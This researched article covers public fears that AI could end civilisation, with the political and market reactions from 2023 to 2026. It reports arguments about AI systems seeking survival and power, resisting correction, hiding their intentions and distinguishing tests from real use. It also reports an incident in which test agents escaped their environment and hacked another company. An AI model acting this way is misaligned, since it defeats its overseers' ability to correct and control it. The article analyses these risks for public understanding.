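# Public fears that AI will end civilisation, and how politics and markets have reacted

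## What people mean by AI ending civilisation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples. Some computer scientists have argued for decades that artificial intelligence (AI) is one too. Since 2023 the argument has spread beyond a small research community, featuring in opinion polls and election campaigns and affecting share prices. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks. No company claims to have built one, though several are trying.

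The people who know AI best disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about where AI is heading. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

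### Extinction, loss of control and collapse

People use words like "doom" and "catastrophe" for at least three different outcomes, and much public confusion comes from switching between them. The simplest outcome is extinction, in which everyone dies.

Permanent loss of human control is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Strictly, only the impossible cases are existential, since people could still recover from the others. Even the impossible cases need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. Whether such a future deserves the same label as extinction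 is debatable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats the claim that it does as a separate premise, and grants that someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future might reject it.

People could also lose control to AI without a struggle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that actively undermine human control from people who passively cede it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call a slow version of this "gradual disempowerment", in which humans gradually lose influence over companies, governments and other institutions without any single moment of takeover.

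A severe but recoverable collapse, such as a depression after mass layoffs or a cyberattack that shuts the banks for weeks, is a different kind of harm. Experts often study it and use strong words like "catastrophic" for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey that asked 272 experts how much harm AI would do over the next five years, with financial loss as one measure of "catastrophic" harm. A pilot showed that a minimum of $10 billion was too low, because estimates of current damage already exceeded it. Other work on global catastrophes sets the minimum at $100 billion or more, an amount of damage that a bad hurricane can cause.

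These differences matter for both politics and markets. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI and someone who expects AI to kill everyone may give the same answer in a poll. Investors can hedge against a crash but not against human extinction, because they could not collect the payout.

### How an AI system could escape control

The argument does not need a malicious machine. In outline it goes:

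1. AI systems come to exceed people at most mental work. This could happen fast through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems.
2. Developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Some very capable systems therefore end up with goals that nobody meant them to have.
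3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, holds more resources and avoids correction. A capable system will tend to pursue those things as well, whatever its final goal.
4. Where its goals conflict with people's, a system that plans better than they do gets its way, much as people get their way with other animals.

Researchers differ widely on how plausible these steps are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

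Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about alignment, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Companies can face this problem when they build chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers may train a model to predict the next word of a text when they want an accurate and helpful product, and that the two aims only partly coincide.

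The claim about survival and power has the least support. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, and respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely. Hinton defends the claim. He told Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". The article is sceptical, with some reason. Hinton had been describing a test in which the experimenters told a chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Such a test can show that a model is able to work out that it must survive to achieve a goal, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model does without such prompting.

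If the claim holds, an AI could do the damage simply by being indifferent to people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two of the best-known proponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human bodies are useful resources and that people depend on many more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

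The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities these scenarios would require. By August 2026 there was evidence of AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. That evidence concerned separate components of the danger and did not show that any system could bring about a full loss of control.

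### The sceptical answer

LeCun first disputes the claim about power. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in 2019, argues that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself. It says people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from violent social primates, in which the two went together. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct that could give rise to a wish to dominate. Orangutans, which are intelligent but live largely alone, mostly do not seek dominance. LeCun told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that even among humans, those who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent.

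This only partly answers Hinton, who argues that machines would work out the usefulness of surviving from the goals people gave them, not that they would inherit an instinct. The reply also has to cover correction, which LeCun addressed in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects engineers to build systems about as smart as a cat, learn how to put guardrails on them, and work upwards from there. Many groups will be doing this at once, he argues, and if one system goes rogue, the well-behaved ones can police it. His favourite comparison is the turbojet, which engineers made reliable through decades of fine-tuning rather than by discovering a general principle of safe jet engines. LeCun accepts that guardrails will sometimes be wrong, but he calls it ridiculous to think that getting them slightly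 wrong means everybody dies.

The events of 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In July it emerged that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had escaped their isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the test environments were leaky and badly designed. Russell describes the danger in nearly the same words, but LeCun meant them as reassurance. He sees a system that escapes through a security flaw to carry out a badly set task as an engineering fault, of the kind that people fix. Anyone persuaded by Russell would see the same incident as a case of the alignment problem that happened to be small enough to survive.

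Much therefore depends on whether people will continue to notice AI's mistakes while they can still correct them. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, finding that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing less reliable. The failures so far, however, have been limited and repairable, as LeCun expects, although OpenAI recognised only after the Hugging Face attack that its own agents had played a part in it.

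In 2024 LeCun agreed with the critics that large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, "are not controllable"; his guardrails were meant for a different design that he was proposing. By October 2026 he was telling an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, after some further conceptual breakthroughs, but he expects that "we will still be their boss".

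Other sceptics object to the subject itself. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it does real harm to technology and to young people when it dominates discussion of AI.

### What a p(doom) figure means

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on an online forum around 2009 and reached newspapers in 2023. There is no standard way to calculate one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that each figure reflects a person's own judgement of how soon advanced AI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Published figures range from far below 1% to above 95%, partly because people really disagree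 and partly because they are answering different questions.

Estimates of the risk that AI will end civilisation refer to different outcomes. In April 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction and an AI takeover, which partly overlap, at about 20% each. A journalist could defensibly report either 20% or 50% as his p(doom).

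Time spans vary just as much. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over a century it is about 0.1% a year.

Some estimates also apply only if powerful AI is built. Christiano assumes in his figures that somebody builds it, while Hubinger has to allow for the chance that nobody does in time. For example, a person might think superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in some period and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Their p(doom) is then 50% if superintelligence arrives and 15% overall (0.3 × 0.5), ignoring other routes to disaster.

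Surveys at least put the same words to many people. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the question:

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the top row, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

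The figure in the middle row is higher than the one in the first row. It should be lower, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

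AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey that four differently worded questions all produced a median of 5% or 10%, and calls the finding robust. That seems fair for small changes of wording, but larger changes have more effect. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower among those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Forecasts of dates also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between median answers to two descriptions of roughly human-level AI.

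Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience an adapted version of the first question in the table. The median answer before the talks fell in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample, and the organisers had also changed the wording a little and offered bands instead of letting people write in a number.

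### The warnings before ChatGPT

The idea is older than the electronic computer, and three early writers raised it without starting a campaign. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion", and found it odd that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction.

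The first warnings to reach a wide public came in 2014. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* that year, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both said that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits or, if people deployed it carelessly, end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that both men advised, published an open letter in which more than 150 original signatories asked for research into making AI safe and beneficial. They attached twelve pages of suggested topics. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had circulated the text to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was being unfair to their field.

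Neither voters nor share prices visibly reacted. A request for research gave voters nothing to vote for and cost companies nothing, whereas the letters of 2023 included a call to halt training and an explicit warning of extinction. There was also little for investors to buy or sell, since DeepMind was a small part of Google and OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. The danger also looked remote. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040.

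In 2022, AI researchers gave dates around 2060 for human-level AI. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar group fourteen months later, the expected date was 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

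## 2023: the warnings reach the general public

After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, anyone with a web browser could hold a conversation with a language model. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December and 2,716 in February. New products kept AI in the news. In early February Microsoft relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that did very well on standardised tests written for people, and a week later Google gave limited access to a rival chatbot, Bard.

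People who heard the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had to imagine a capable machine, but by the spring of 2023 they could talk to one on their phones.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's new open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March but reached the newspapers about a week later. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue.

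The letter gave its reasons as four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two concern existential risk, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The letter also said "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems.

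Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the draft, both signed. So did the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield, who shared a Nobel Prize with Geoffrey Hinton the following year. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind, but nobody who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that somebody leaked the letter on social media before the staff were ready, that people maliciously added false names to the early signatures, and that the staff had since tightened their checks.

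Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the letter's genuine signatories what they believed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One person admitted to not having read it all.

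The 37 signatories who responded to an email had signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted to influence governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will", said Alan Winfield, who works on the ethics of robots. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Because they chose to respond, they cannot be taken to represent all of the more than 27,000 people who signed, but their answers show that newspapers were wrong if they treated every signature as support for the view that AI might kill everyone.

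### Yudkowsky's reply in TIME

In an article for TIME on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that he had refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

He argued that there would be only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first superhuman system went wrong, nobody would be left to learn from it. The field of AI was more than sixty years old, and he thought that making such a system safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He saw no serious plan for doing it. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, which he said should make any sensible person panic. To show how lightly the industry took the problem, he quoted Microsoft's chief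 executive, Satya Nadella, boasting that the new Bing had made Google dance.

The policy he wanted was much harsher than a pause:

- an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces;
- the closure of all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would come down over the years as algorithms became more efficient;
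- tracking of every GPU sold;
- a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The last item drew most of the anger. Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that would not join. Over the next two days he clarified that he meant lawful force by states to uphold an agreement, as with any law, and that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that a country might retaliate after losing a data centre. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to enforce a treaty against countries that had never signed it, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

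Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" shared his expectation. That may be true of the small circle he had in mind, but Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers later that year found far lower median estimates, of 5% or 10%.

The day after the article appeared, it came up in the White House press room. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying and asked whether she would agree that it did not sound good. The White House (2023) transcript records laughter, including hers. Doocy admitted that the line sounded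 crazy and asked whether it was. She again cited the comprehensive process. Fox News ran a separate story on the exchange, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

### How a pause would have worked

A pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to turn into a rule, because nobody can know exactly how capable a model will be before training it. The Future of Life Institute proposed to go by compute, the total amount of computation used in a training run, which most researchers accepted as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold, though the institute did not say what the threshold should be. The obvious choice was the compute used for GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published that figure. The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments dated 12 April, relied on an outside researcher's estimate that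 GPT-4 had used about 700% more compute than the next largest model.

A fixed threshold would also have weakened over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Unlike the letter, Yudkowsky's proposal addressed this by lowering the compute ceiling over time, though the difference would probably have been small during a six-month pause.

The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but did not say who would verify it. The April brief goes further, proposing that governments monitor data centres and that anyone wanting a large amount of compute for AI first complete a risk assessment. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to know who their customers were. Chips could also carry built-in software that alerts regulators to an unauthorised training run. Independent auditors would have to certify the most powerful systems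 before release.

Compute suits this kind of control better than talent, data or algorithms do. The most advanced models of the time needed thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. But the brief was a plan for permanent regulation, and very little of it existed in April 2023. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a licensing rule for exporting advanced chips to certain countries, which some Chinese firms were already evading by renting computers in the cloud. If the companies had agreed to pause that spring, outsiders would have had few ways to check that they had done so.

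During the six months, AI labs and independent experts were meant to agree on shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Politicians would meanwhile start work on new regulators, liability law and public funding for safety research. The institute accepted that all this would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would build the political will to finish it. Its precedent came from biology, where scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for continuing the work at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

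### The objections, and what the companies did

Few people expected the companies to comply with the letter's call for a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop as well. The Future of Life Institute agreed that this distrust was a problem, but thought it could also be an argument for the letter. It believed that the companies would privately like a pause and kept going because of competitors, so a joint public promise would relieve the pressure. This did not settle which company would promise first, so the letter needed its fallback of a government moratorium.

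Other critics said that a pause would let rival countries, usually China, catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that no country wins by building a system it cannot control. The first argument depended on the pause staying short, but the letter asked for at least six months and the institute expected the follow-up work to take longer. Yudkowsky's position was more consistent on this point but far harder to put into practice. He wanted China in the agreement from the start and thought the United States would have to show that it was not seeking an advantage.

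Another weakness was that the pause had no research agenda. The signatories asked labs to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned, among other things, but proposed no experiments or milestones. The letter's only test for when training could resume was the standard of reasonable doubt. The details were still missing six months later, when David Manheim (2023) wrote in *What's in a Pause?* that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that had none. Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI policy, was not calling for a pause at the time. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) wrote that a pause would be useful only if people spent it building the institutions that would reduce the risk after it ended.

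By then the six months were nearly over, and no frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models of its time) had announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but it kept building on GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, and it released a chatbot in November.

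The letter may still have slowed AI development somewhat. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but admitted that it was impossible to know how fast they would otherwise have gone. The companies' public actions that year offer little support for his guess.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google, where he had worked for more than a decade, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), he said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter or a second letter a few days later, in which 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, warned of the risks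 of AI. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he was still an employee. He tweeted that he had not left in order to criticise Google, the Daily Times reported.

For decades Hinton had assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain, but by 2023 he suspected that they had a better way of learning. He explained why at a conference two days after the newspaper story, which Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. Many copies of one model can also run on different machines and share what each learns, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching.

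He made no demands, saying he wished he had a simple solution to push but didn't. He thought stopping development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. He had some hope that rival countries would cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for everyone.

Hinton's departure probably persuaded people mainly because he had helped to invent the technology and had given up a job to talk about it, rather than because of these arguments. Yudkowsky had been saying more alarming things for twenty years, but from outside the universities and the big companies. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, since Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him, drew the opposite conclusion.

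### The first protest groups

A few people began to protest in public. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, and the group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Like the letter, PauseAI wanted a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, but it wanted an international halt with no fixed time limit. The halt would last until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. On 24 May a handful of protesters gathered outside University College London while Altman was speaking there. In November PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding the first international summit on AI safety.

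These gatherings were tiny, but they changed who was making public demands. Until then the demands had come from scientists, executives and professional risk researchers, and people without those credentials could do little more than add their names to a list.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the shortest of the year's warnings, the one-sentence, 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks on that scale such as pandemics and nuclear war.

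The extinction statement, unlike the pause letter, was signed by the people building the technology, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list. Bill Gates, US Congress member Ted Lieu and several professors from Chinese universities also signed. Fortune reported more than 300 signatories on the day of release. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. They also pointed out that no leader of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had signed.

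Many people could agree to the sentence because it contains no probability, date or policy. One signatory might think extinction very unlikely but worth some effort to prevent, as many people think of an asteroid strike, while another might expect it within ten years. Altman could sign without slowing any work at OpenAI. Bengio, Russell and several others signed both the statement and the call for a pause, so some supporters of the pause evidently thought the two complemented each other.

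In a short preamble, the organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many took them seriously, so that each person would know that the others knew. A researcher who privately worried about extinction could now see that the heads of three leading companies would say so in public, and so could a minister or a journalist. The statement achieved that narrow aim, two months after the idea had drawn laughter in the White House press room.

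Sceptics remained unconvinced. A week later Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Others accused the AI companies of promoting their products, or said that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing.

### How far the news changed

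The best measurement of the change in coverage comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. (Their abstract speaks of a tenfold rise, but these figures give a little over six.)

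They then used software that labels each sentence with the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because the total number of articles also grew, these sites went from publishing roughly 50 such articles a month to nearly 380. Warnings tripled as a share of all the labelled situations.

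Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period to identify the source of the danger. One judged that it was AI in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This category is the study's closest measure of fear for civilisation, and it was still a minority of the sentences. The researchers excluded paywalled sites, including the New York Times, and their data end on 31 May, a day after the Statement on AI Risk.

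Swedish newspapers followed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorts articles by whether their central argument is about short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. From January 2023, articles on short-term risks increased most and those on long-term risks increased more modestly, but most articles made no central argument about risk.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched a news database on 8 June for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, and only about 200 in British newspapers (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). The true numbers must be higher, because her search would have missed articles that didn't use this technical phrase, such as a tabloid story about robots wiping us out. Nerlich had never heard the term "alignment"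 used about AI before she began writing, but now she saw it everywhere.

Headlines about AI were at their most extreme around June 2023. TIME's cover for 12 June read "The End of Humanity", which Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* presents as the high point of a competition between editors. Google searches for existential risk from AI also jumped that spring, then fell over the following months, while interest in AI ethics and copyright kept growing.

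## 2023 to August 2026: what governments did

Newspapers became somewhat less interested in human extinction after the summer of 2023, just as governments were starting to act on it. Official concern about the worst outcomes rose, fell and partly returned over the next three years. Politicians seldom acted on the fear of extinction alone. Most were also worried about something more immediate, such as weapons, hacking, jobs or China, and they usually based their actions on that.

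### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the Statement on AI Risk. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read out in an imitation of his voice.

Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea. He said you can't just go and build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed because her company wanted rules for particular uses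 of AI rather than for the technology itself. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them before. The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Graham and two other senators as supporters of a federal AI agency.

Blumenthal raised extinction by quoting an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, but he did not mention anyone dying.

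The senators also asked about fake election information, the survival of local newspapers and songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Several seem to have been moved less by superintelligence than by regret that Congress had done so little about social media. They did not want to repeat that mistake, but Congress did not create the agency.

### What Biden's order made companies report

President Joe Biden did not wait for Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents some power over industry for the sake of national defence. Much of the order concerned privacy, civil rights and workers. The part that dealt with catastrophe covered "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines as large,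 general models that could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. The definition gives three examples of how a model might do so:

- by making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- by escaping human control through deception.

Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training of such models and how they were protecting it from attack. They had to report who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until officials wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software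 flaws, or copy itself.

The order set a provisional compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of that, so the duty applied mainly to the next generation of models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would take just under twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, but real training runs are well below full speed, so a month is more realistic.

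By the end of 2023, American policy therefore covered loss of control, along with two dangers that involve people misusing AI. The reporting rules gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office.

### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

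Among heads of government, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was the most clearly influenced by the extinction warning. Four days before Biden signed his order, Sunak read out the whole Statement on AI Risk in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk of extinction, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

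He did not propose limits, however. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He wanted the government to be able to test AI models itself instead of relying on companies to assess their own. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced the world's first AI Safety Institute.

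On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted ministers and executives at Bletchley Park. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but does not mention extinction. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised research and further meetings but no binding rules.

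The summit's practical results came from smaller agreements. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The United States was setting up its own safety institute. Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair a scientific review, modelled on the UN's climate panel, that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. The institutes could test only what companies chose to show them, but governments now employed people to look for dangerous capabilities.

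### Europe's law and China's position

The European Union went further than Britain or the United States and passed a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, as a kind of product-safety law for uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations of 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken these rules, partly to protect European start-ups.

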